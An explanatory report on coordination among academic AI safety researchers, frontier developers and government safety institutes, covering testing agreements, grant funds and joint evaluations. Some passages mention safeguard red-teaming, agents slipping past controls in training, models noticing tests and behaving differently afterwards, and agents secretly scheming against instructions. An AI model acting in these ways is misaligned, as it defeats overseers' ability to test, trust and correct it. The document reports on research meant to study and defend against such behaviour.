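# Coordinating academic safety researchers, frontier AI developers and AI safety institutes

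## What does each of the three groups have that the others need?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could do serious harm, through misuse or their own unwanted behaviour, and how to prevent it. Three groups do most of it. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI. Academic safety researchers work at universities or at independent non-profits such as Redwood Research, and don't answer to a developer or a government testing body. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and do or fund research on their risks. The UK founded the first, now called the AI Security Institute.

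Each of the three groups has things that the other two cannot easily buy or build. Since 2023, governments, companies and universities have therefore tried to bring the groups together through testing agreements, grant funds, consortia and laws.

### Developers: models, machines and incident records

A developer has a new model before anyone else does and decides what outsiders may do with it. Model access ranges from sending prompts and reading the replies to examining the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, developers released 45 through an API, an interface that passes prompts in and answers back while the weights stay on the company's servers. They withheld the training code of 80 of the 95.

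Companies made 87 of the 95 models on Epoch AI's list. Universities made one on their own and five jointly with companies, while OpenAI alone made 19. Epoch AI includes a model for a technical advance, historical importance or a high citation count, so the list can leave out modest university models. But safety researchers mostly want to study the leading models, and the list is a fair guide to those.

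Computing power has moved the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts companies' share of the capacity in its dataset at 40% in 2019 and 80% in 2025, when governments and universities together held less than 20%. By Epoch AI's count, private capacity multiplied by 2.7 each year and public capacity by 1.8. In May 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan, had less than a quarter of the performance of the largest known industry cluster, xAI's Colossus, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. El Capitan belongs to a US nuclear weapons laboratory, so even the public share overstates what a university group can use.

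Individual academic researchers have little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Public programmes help somewhat. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run its permanent successor. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review that the UK institute coordinates, predicted that efforts to widen access would be useful but unlikely to do much about the divide.

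More computing power alone would not make up the whole difference. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that institutions with more computing power tend to produce more-cited work on large general-purpose models, but some highly cited papers come from institutions with little of it. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), which studies the use of AI in the sciences, finds that projects with industry co-authors are more likely to extend models, even after controlling for funding and computing power. The paper tentatively suggests that these co-authors bring engineering know-how with them, though company researchers may also simply choose such projects.

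Developers also hold the records of what has gone wrong, such as the logs from when an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) slips past its controls in training. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards body NIST, which houses the US institute, issued ten voluntary practices for such cases. The practices recommend telling the government about an incident, but they don't oblige companies to hand over the records. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

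### Academic researchers: independence, odd methods and publication

Academic safety researchers can reach conclusions unfavorable to a company without losing their jobs, whereas much of the evidence on AI safety comes from people with a stake in the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. Government institutes have also tested models, so "entirely" is an overstatement, but they did so with the developers' consent.

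Universities also have room for work that no product needs. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) draws on studies of how AI research has changed and reports that the field has narrowed to fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies take part. This is a practical worry for safety because a team that tries only familiar attacks will miss unfamiliar weaknesses. The paper also cites a figure that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, which leaves fewer people to do unfamiliar work elsewhere.

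Academics usually publish their work, unless they have given up that freedom in return for access. Companies choose what they release, and a government can withhold its findings. In August 2026 Congress began asking why the US institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. In November the institute did ask for public comment on a draft about measuring how much help a model gives its user, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. That draft covers methods and does not give test results for named companies. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new official term for AI.)

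### Institutes: authority, secrets and a neutral table

An institute acts for a government, which gives it standing with developers. Developers have given the British and American institutes access to models by agreement, as the institutes have had no power to seize a model and test it. The UK AI Security Institute tells prospective recruits that it has "priority access to top models", which few universities could claim. It can also bring competitors together. In 2024 it held an invitation-only conference for AI companies and researchers on safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer says what it will do as its models become more dangerous.

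Institutes can also draw on classified information. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon depends partly on knowledge that governments classify and a university chemist cannot look up. The US institute wrote the October incident practices with the National Security Agency, and also took comments from a task group in a NIST-run consortium of outside organisations.

### One question that needs all of them

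Suppose someone wants to know whether a safeguard works in a model that its developer has not yet released. A safeguard is anything meant to keep a model from giving dangerous help, such as training to refuse certain requests or a second program that screens prompts and blocks some of them.

The developer has to provide the model, preferably in two versions, one with the safeguard and one without. If testers have only the version with the safeguard and get no dangerous answer, they cannot tell whether the safeguard worked or the model never knew the answer. The developer should also disclose which attacks have already succeeded, or outsiders will spend weeks rediscovering them. Somebody also has to pay for the computing needed to run many attempts, because a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts will probably show no failures in the first twenty.

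The institute has to help decide what counts as dangerous, and to keep the test questions secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US institute. The questions are dual-use, meaning that the same answer could serve a good or a bad purpose. Scale kept them private so that no model could have trained on them, and tested about 30 frontier models. Models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. The figures are Scale's own, and answering an ambiguous question is not always wrong. But the researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, and they did not find that pattern.

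Someone determined to get a forbidden answer from a model will disguise the question. Academic researchers can devise attacks that nobody at the company thought of, check the statistics, and publish enough of the method for others to repeat the test on the next model. If they aren't involved, a pass may mean only that the model withstood the attacks its developer already knew about. Everyone else needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. Otherwise, they can find failures only after the public has the model.

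### From Bletchley to the new names

The institutes are young. Britain's began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to OpenMined, one of its partners, the taskforce started with a single frontier AI researcher and after 18 weeks had agreements with 11 organisations, including Redwood Research, Apollo Research and RAND. At the end of October, the government announced that an AI Safety Institute would carry on the work. A few days later, political leaders and the main AI companies met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit and agreed that the risks of advanced AI were significant and that testing was important.

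The United States founded its own institute in the Commerce Department under President Biden. In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed a partnership, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

In 2025 the UK and US governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The UK body became the AI Security Institute and the US body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names are weak evidence of a change in the institutes' work. The UK institute still funds research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend, which is hardly security in the ordinary sense. In autumn 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the US body was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards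 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI's position is the weaker of the two. ABC News gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days; his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Some critics fear that politics will bias the findings, while others expect that closeness to the president will bring prominence and money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law. Until Congress passes such a law, any partner that relies on CAISI's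 authority depends on the support of whichever administration is in office.

### Networks, and how far anyone has to join them

An agreement between one institute and one developer is a partnership of two. A research network has at least three independent organisations that do or share research towards a common goal. The definition adapts one from Provan and Kenis (2008), in *Modes of Network Governance*, the standard work on how such groups run themselves. They distinguish three forms. The members may run the network together. One member may lead, as a hospital often does in community health. Or a separate coordinating body may run it and do nothing else; the term in the literature is network administrative organisation. Provan and Kenis expect each form to work under different conditions:

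| Who runs the network | Number of members | Trust among members | Agreement on goals | Need for joint skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members together | Few | Widespread | High | Low |
| One lead member | Moderate | Sparse, centred on the leader | Moderately low | Moderate |
| A coordinating body | Moderate to many | Moderate; members monitor the body | Moderately high | High |

Size matters because someone has to maintain the relationship between each pair of members. Eight organisations make 28 pairs, and twenty make 190. Provan and Kenis think that a network run jointly by its members works best with fewer than six to eight of them. They present all this as propositions based on earlier studies and their own observation, and did not test them in the article. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a later review of the empirical papers that cite them, concludes that researchers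 have widely adopted their vocabulary, which supports using the terms more than it supports trusting the predictions.

Who runs a network is one matter, and whether anyone had to join is another. A funder can appoint the lead member, and members can set up a coordinating body of their own accord. Provan and Kenis separate networks that members start themselves from those that are mandated or contracted. For AI safety a finer scale is useful, from most compulsion to least:

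1. A legal duty to join. A statute says who must take part.
2. Membership as a condition of money. Nobody has to join, but whoever stays out gets no grant.
3. Free entry to a form that a sponsor has fixed. A government or foundation lays down the structure and the tasks, and organisations come in or stay away as they please.
4. A network that its members formed themselves. They chose each other and may leave without penalty.

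A network is mandated if it is required by law or as a condition of funding, and voluntary if its members formed it themselves. A network falls in between if a sponsor sets its structure but members choose whether to join.

The same step can affect members very differently. A university researcher with four GPUs and no cloud budget has a strong reason to accept a condition attached to a grant. A frontier developer does not need the grant, so unless the law requires it to join, a government that wants it in the network has to offer it something else.

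## How do safety institutes and developers work together?

A developer that signs an agreement with an institute gains access to the government's expertise in national security. Microsoft gave this reason in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announced its agreements with the American and British institutes in May 2026. In return, the institutes examine models that few people outside the company have seen. The agreements are voluntary and follow much the same steps.

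### The steps of an agreement

The developer and the institute first sign a general agreement that also covers models the company has yet to build. The American institute announced its first two memoranda of understanding, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under them, the institute receives each company's major new models before and after their public release. NIST did not say who decides which models are major, or how long before release the company must send them.

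The developer then prepares the model, with or without its safeguards. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. For tests of the safeguards themselves, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute non-public tools and safeguard details, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

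The institute's own staff run the tests. In the United States, evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and specialists from several agencies regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where staff and computers are cleared to handle government secrets. Testers there can ask a model questions that would be dangerous to publish and check its answers against what weapons specialists know.

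NIST does not say whether a company's engineers can see the results of classified tests without a security clearance. If they cannot, the company could learn that its model failed without learning enough to fix it. NIST also does not say how many classified tests there have been, so the clause may describe regular practice or only a possibility.

Institutes give developers their findings as advice. In 2024 the American institute and its British partner planned to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements". An institute that finds a serious fault can urge the company to wait, but it has no announced power under these agreements to stop a release.

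Public reporting on model tests varies by country and year. In late 2024, the British and American institutes published reports on the models they had tested together. The British institute still names models and gives figures, but the American institute no longer does.

Companies can probably leave their agreements with safety institutes easily. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the American memoranda as not legally binding, which suggests that a company could stop sending models without breaking the law. A company can also withhold one model and remain a partner for the rest, as Anthropic did with the British institute in September 2026.

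### Five American agreements

The May 2026 agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the two companies that had already signed up. By then the commerce secretary had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. This appeals to companies because they can deal with one office first instead of several agencies that each want to see their models.

CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the earlier partnerships as the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not say which clauses changed, but its two announcements differ in emphasis. In 2024 NIST described joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, with the British institute as a close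 partner. In 2026 it put national security first, included "the state of international AI competition" among the things the government wanted to understand, and did not mention Britain.

A press release is not reliable evidence of what a contract says, and the day-to-day testing may have changed little. Still, a developer now shows its unreleased models to an office that also has an interest in how American companies compare with foreign ones. That interest could make the government more eager to work with developers, because it wants to know what the models can do, but also less willing to share what it learns.

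By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since the first memoranda, a respectable pace for such a small body. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because it seems to include assessments after release as well as before, and NIST did not break it down by company, model or type of risk. The evaluations might also range from a standard set of questions that takes an afternoon to work that takes a team several weeks. The count also does not show how often developers changed their models because of the results.

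Chris Fall, the director who welcomed the new partners in May, left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST was still doubling as acting director in November, according to an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, the same story reports. It may have done so because it values the test results, or because it prefers a tester without powers to a regulator that has them.

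CAISI also has agreements with companies that build tests. It announced a partnership with Scale AI in February 2025, and about twenty months later the partnership produced its first benchmark, DualChem, the set of chemistry questions described earlier. FedScoop reports that the best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly and models in general about half. In twenty months, a developer may release several models while the people who will test them are still writing and reviewing the questions.

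### The British partnerships

The UK AI Security Institute made its own agreement with Microsoft in May 2026. *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the institute's announcement, names three subjects: how to evaluate high-risk capabilities, how to tell whether safeguards work, and how conversational AI affects people who use it in sensitive situations. The third is closer to what a university psychologist would study than to research on weapons or hacking. Companies have the conversations such a study would need, but neither partner has said that Microsoft will share any.

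Microsoft says it will work with CAISI on adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The two plan to develop common datasets and procedures so that another team can repeat a test and get a comparable result. Microsoft presents both partnerships mainly as research on methods, though it says they include tests of its own frontier models. It doesn't promise either institute a set number of models or a minimum period for testing them. Google DeepMind, already a partner of the British institute, has also signed a new research memorandum with it.

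Joint research of this kind takes longer to produce results than testing a single model, but the results may stay useful for longer. A finding about one model loses most of its usefulness when the developer replaces that model, while a sound method for measuring safeguards can be used again on the next one.

### Finding holes in safeguards

The best evidence that the agreements change products comes from work on safeguards. Specialists from the British institute look for ways around the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI have built, and report what they find so that the companies can fix the weaknesses before attackers exploit them. CAISI has done the same, and both companies described the results in September 2025.

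OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute examined the protections against biological misuse in OpenAI's products and submitted more than a dozen reports. OpenAI said the reports led to engineering fixes, changes in how it enforced its rules, and further training of the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

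Anthropic gave the testers several versions of its safeguards, including early ones. The testers found weaknesses that the company then repaired, and one type of weakness led it to restructure part of its protection. Continuing access probably made this possible, because testers who see successive versions can check whether a repair worked and whether it created another weakness, which they can't do if they see the system only once.

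These are the companies' own accounts, and companies have an incentive to describe faults they fixed. The institute welcomed both accounts and confirmed that it had received the deeper access, which makes them more credible. But an outsider can learn little from a dozen reports without knowing how serious each reported fault was, how long the testers had searched, and which faults remained when the product went on sale.

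### The model that Britain did not get

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to the UK institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. Anthropic offered the model only to some American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. The UK institute still had access to at least one American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it tested in the same week.

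A likely reason emerged three weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Politico and Bloomberg that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, but the reports do not prove that the request explains the decision about Mythos 5.1.

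Over the summer, the US government had already barred Anthropic from giving an earlier generation of its models to foreign nationals, over concerns that users could get around the safeguards. The government later restored access. British testers, whose job includes looking for such weaknesses, therefore depended on a US export decision.

In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal by the Americans after lobbying by Narayan. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* makes the change look less clear-cut, because ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access and Narayan named only one of the models under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how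 long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The obstacle in this episode was Anthropic's home government, which was not a party to the agreement. The evidence suggests that the institute and Anthropic still trusted each other. The Cabinet Office said throughout that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic, and Anthropic had spent years letting the same people search for faults in its safeguards. Even when an institute and a developer trust each other completely, they may have to stop if the developer's home government objects. Most frontier developers are American, so every institute outside the United States has this problem to some degree.

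### A test that the public could read about

By December the UK institute was again publishing detailed results on new OpenAI models. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network and its hardest hacking test so far. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute planted no route for the attacker to find. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through.

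GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost:

| Model | Result | Median time per run | Median cost per run |
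|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | n/a | n/a |

OpenAI supplied the models without the guardrails against cyberattacks that the public versions have. The results therefore show what the models can do, but don't show how often a member of the public could get them to do it. The institute also listed limitations of the network. Its computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack, some standard security features were off, and the software lacked recent updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

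That last admission is useful because it lets readers allow for the mistake. Nobody outside the institute could have known about it from a report that said only whether the models passed or failed. Readers can now decide that the test overstates the danger to a well-defended company. They can also accept the institute's own view that the models are probably more capable than these results show, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human helper might all have improved their performance.

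The National Cyber Security Centre immediately used the findings to advise organisations to treat cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to take old systems offline. It also warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended network. Few academic groups could have produced advice with the same reach, and the centre could hardly have based public advice on a result that had to stay secret.

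The handover date also matters because these runs take so long. At GPT-6 Astra's median pace, a dozen consecutive runs would take about three weeks. Testers with enough computers can do several at once, but they still have to examine what the model did, correct mistakes in the test and perhaps start again. An institute that gets a model a few days before release can ask it thousands of short questions, but would struggle to complete many runs of this length. The newest models differ most from older ones in this kind of long, independent work.

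### Joint tests between institutes

Testing the same model in several countries could save effort if the institutes measure the same thing. Ten members founded a network for this in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but by February 2026 the AI Security Institute was using the network's present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

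In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a supplied text without making things up, and its performance in several languages. They wanted to learn how to run a joint test, and harmless questions made it easier for the three governments to share everything.

In 2025, institutes ran a larger exercise, testing Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English, such as those against requests for help with crime or for private information, also work in other languages. The safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in the other languages. The testers also found that they couldn't rely on another AI model alone to grade the responses, because human reviewers who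 knew the language sometimes disagreed with its grades. A single institute would have had difficulty finding this out because it would have needed fluent reviewers for all ten languages.

In July 2025 the network tested AI agents. One group of tests covered whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, again in several languages, and another covered cybersecurity. As before, the institutes mainly aimed to improve their methods and did not set out to rank the models.

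These exercises are useful evidence that institutes can work with each other. They are much weaker evidence that institutes can share a developer's secrets, because the first two used models whose weights anyone could download. No company had to show an unreleased model to ten governments, and the events of September 2026 suggest that this would be far harder to arrange.

Smaller institutes may gain more from agreements with a well-connected partner. The UK and Australia signed one in May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries aim to share information on new capabilities and risks and how best to test for them. That would spare Australia some early mistakes. It would not by itself give Australia access to a model, because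 the UK received its access from a company under a separate agreement.

### What the announcements leave out

The announcements of the American agreements and of Microsoft's British partnership describe their purposes at more length than their terms. Several missing details would change how much confidence an outsider should have in the tests:

| Undisclosed term | What an outsider cannot judge |
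|---|---|
| How long before release the institute gets the model | Whether the testers had time for long or unusual attempts |
| Which models the company has to offer | Whether a company can hold back the model that most needs testing |
| Whether the company may review or block a report | Whether the published results are a fair selection |
| What the company must do about a serious finding | Whether it released the model with known faults |
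| Who else in government may see and use the results | Whether testing also serves intelligence or trade policy |
| How much notice either side must give before leaving | Whether a company could withdraw when a test goes badly |

Governments have good reason to keep some of this work secret. Publishing the questions used to test a model's knowledge of weapons could help someone build one, and would make the test unreliable. A company also won't show an institute how its safeguards work if competitors or attackers can read about it a month later. These reasons don't apply to a notice period or a minimum number of days for testing, which the institutes could publish without revealing anything about a model.

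By contrast, the US White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer could then truthfully announce that it followed the government's framework without outsiders knowing what it had agreed to do.

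## How are university researchers brought in?

A university has no unreleased model to offer, so it rarely gets the kind of agreement that a developer signs with an institute. Most university researchers come in through grants, and some through consortia or short joint projects. The value of each route to researchers depends on who sets the research agenda, who pays, what they receive besides money, and whether they get access to the developers' own models and staff. Most routes offer money or computing power but very little of that access.

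### A government fund with company money in it

The Alignment Project is the largest route so far open to university researchers in many countries. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. The first backers included the Canadian institute, two British public research funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian institute and several others joined, which brought the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

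OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and almost half of the new money. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives no figure for Microsoft. The cash total seems to exclude computing. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation through which Canada's institute contributes, listed up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits in addition to the original £15 million.

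These are large sums for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of such work, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight research in 2024. The British fund started with about $20 million, spread over projects lasting up to two years.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage application process for research grants. Applicants first submit a short form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the project will deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. Assessors judge whether the idea is relevant, feasible, new and usable, and whether the team can carry it out. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks improving the full proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert AISI assigns. A separate panel assesses the final version, which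 is sensible because a sponsor would find it hard to reject a proposal after spending a month on it.

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. About one applicant in 13 got a grant, and most of the rest were rejected on the short form. AISI drew up the original timetable before it knew how many people would apply. It allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, and hoped to make the final decisions by 19 November. It announced the grants on 20 February.

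AISI sets a broad agenda and lets applicants choose their own methods. Its *Our priority research areas* asks for work on either how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. A board of advisers guides the fund's direction. AISI lists five university professors on the board, along with the head of Redwood Research and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind.

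One of the professors is Yoshua Bengio, who also founded LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant. AISI features the project in its announcement but doesn't say whether Bengio had any part in the selection. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but AISI could easily have added a sentence on how it handled this one.

Companies may also have had some say in which projects were chosen. The guidance lets each funder review applications and score them by its own criteria, but does not explain how AISI combines those scores with the panel's. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money did not influence the selection and only let the fund support more projects that had already passed review. At an average of £450,000 a project, OpenAI's contribution would pay for about twelve. The timing makes OpenAI's account credible, but Anthropic and AWS were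 backers from the start and had the chance to score applications in the first round.

AISI pays grants monthly in arrears, after the researcher has reported on agreed milestones. A university can pay salaries while it waits, but a non-profit with three employees may struggle to do the same. AISI considers making one advance payment in exceptional cases. Much of the £27 million will therefore reach researchers in 2027 or later, if they meet their milestones.

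### Economists, physicists and models that notice tests

The fund has drawn in people who would not ordinarily work on AI safety. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information change people's incentives, want to apply the same tools to AI systems. Part of their project concerns memory. The builder of an AI system can decide what it remembers, which may allow rules that would never work with people, since an employer can't make a human adviser forget a confidential conversation.

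Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Their method follows a known probability distribution, so researchers could in principle calculate how likely each kind of solution is. The group will test the method at a larger scale and try to steer training away from simple solutions in which the model misbehaves.

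LawZero is building a system with two parts, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should assess claims without pursuing aims of its own.

A grant to the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, pays for five full-time researchers for two years. They study test awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well in the test and differently afterwards, which would undermine much of the work of safety institutes. The group plans to publish tests, training recipes and software for examining and changing a model's internal states.

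These projects need very different things from a developer. The economists can do much of their work on paper. The Tübingen group has to look inside models, which credits for prompting a commercial model do not allow. It can use models with publicly available weights, but it will then have to argue that its findings also hold for the leading closed models.

AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers grantees cloud computing, credits for using models through an API, and discussions with an expert on AISI's alignment team. It does not offer them access to unreleased models or time with a developer's engineers. For a mathematician who has never worked on AI safety, the expert may be more useful than the credits. The expert may also know a good deal about unreleased models, though confidentiality will limit what they can share.

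OpenAI defends this division of labour. It considers developers best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and wants outsiders to pursue theoretical and exploratory ideas that may not fit any company's plans. This argument is convenient for a company that would rather give money than access. But Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist and formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, came to a similar view. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls thinking when he left DeepMind that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a developer, a view he now calls "a bad take".

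Irving still thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the newest models. In his experience, though, company safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink. He also cites AISI's research on AI control, which aims to stop a model from causing harm even if it tries to, as useful work that began without a developer's safeguards to study. No developer had such protections at the time, so AISI's researchers invented defences and attacked them in simulated games. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems of this kind. Irving does not claim that AISI's research caused this, but the example shows that outsiders can work on a problem before the companies have a product to test.

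### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the government promised a second round for the summer. By August the project's website listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI said it expected to run other academic grant programmes, but gave no reason for the change.

A lack of money is one possible explanation. In February the government described the £27 million as available for research. According to a later statement on the website, AISI had awarded more than £27 million in the first round. If that is right, the first round used all the money, and a second would have needed more from the backers.

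Staffing is another possible reason for the missing second round. In June, Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team, which had run the project, announced Sequent, a new non-profit based mainly in Berkeley. Irving cited family reasons for leaving the institute and planned to stay on as an adviser. No direct evidence links the departures to the missing round, but the fund had promised its grantees support from this team, and a second group of sixty would have needed a lot of it.

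Sequent will also compete with universities for people. It wants to raise $100–150 million at first, about three or four times the Alignment Project's total funding, and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. One of its founders, Daniel Murfet, had already given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. The founders admit they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and they don't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. Universities would then be training the field's young researchers with fewer of the people best able to teach them.

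One of the first papers to result, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), credits grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Midtraining comes between a model's long initial training on general text and its final tuning, and some researchers use it to teach a model good behaviour early. OpenAI had published its own work on the same method in March, so the funding supported outside scrutiny of something a developer cares about.

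A few papers would be a normal output seven months after the grants. The Tübingen project runs for two years, and others are probably similar, so it won't be possible to judge the first round fairly until at least 2028. That is a long time in this field, and a sponsor can't wait that long to decide whether to pay for a second round.

### The developers' own fund

Developers also pay for outside research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Its AI Safety Fund started in late 2023 with over $10 million from the four companies and philanthropic backers, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

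The fund asked for proposals on narrower subjects than the Alignment Project did: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, such as AI-generated images. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Only four are universities: Caltech, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. The others are non-profits and companies, including Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly works against its instructions.

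Morgan State's project compares how well people carry out cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools. A university can run this kind of experiment well because it requires participants and careful design more than access to an unreleased model. The Illinois group evaluates the cyber risks of agents that operate a computer. It could use commercial models, but the results would cover only publicly available systems.

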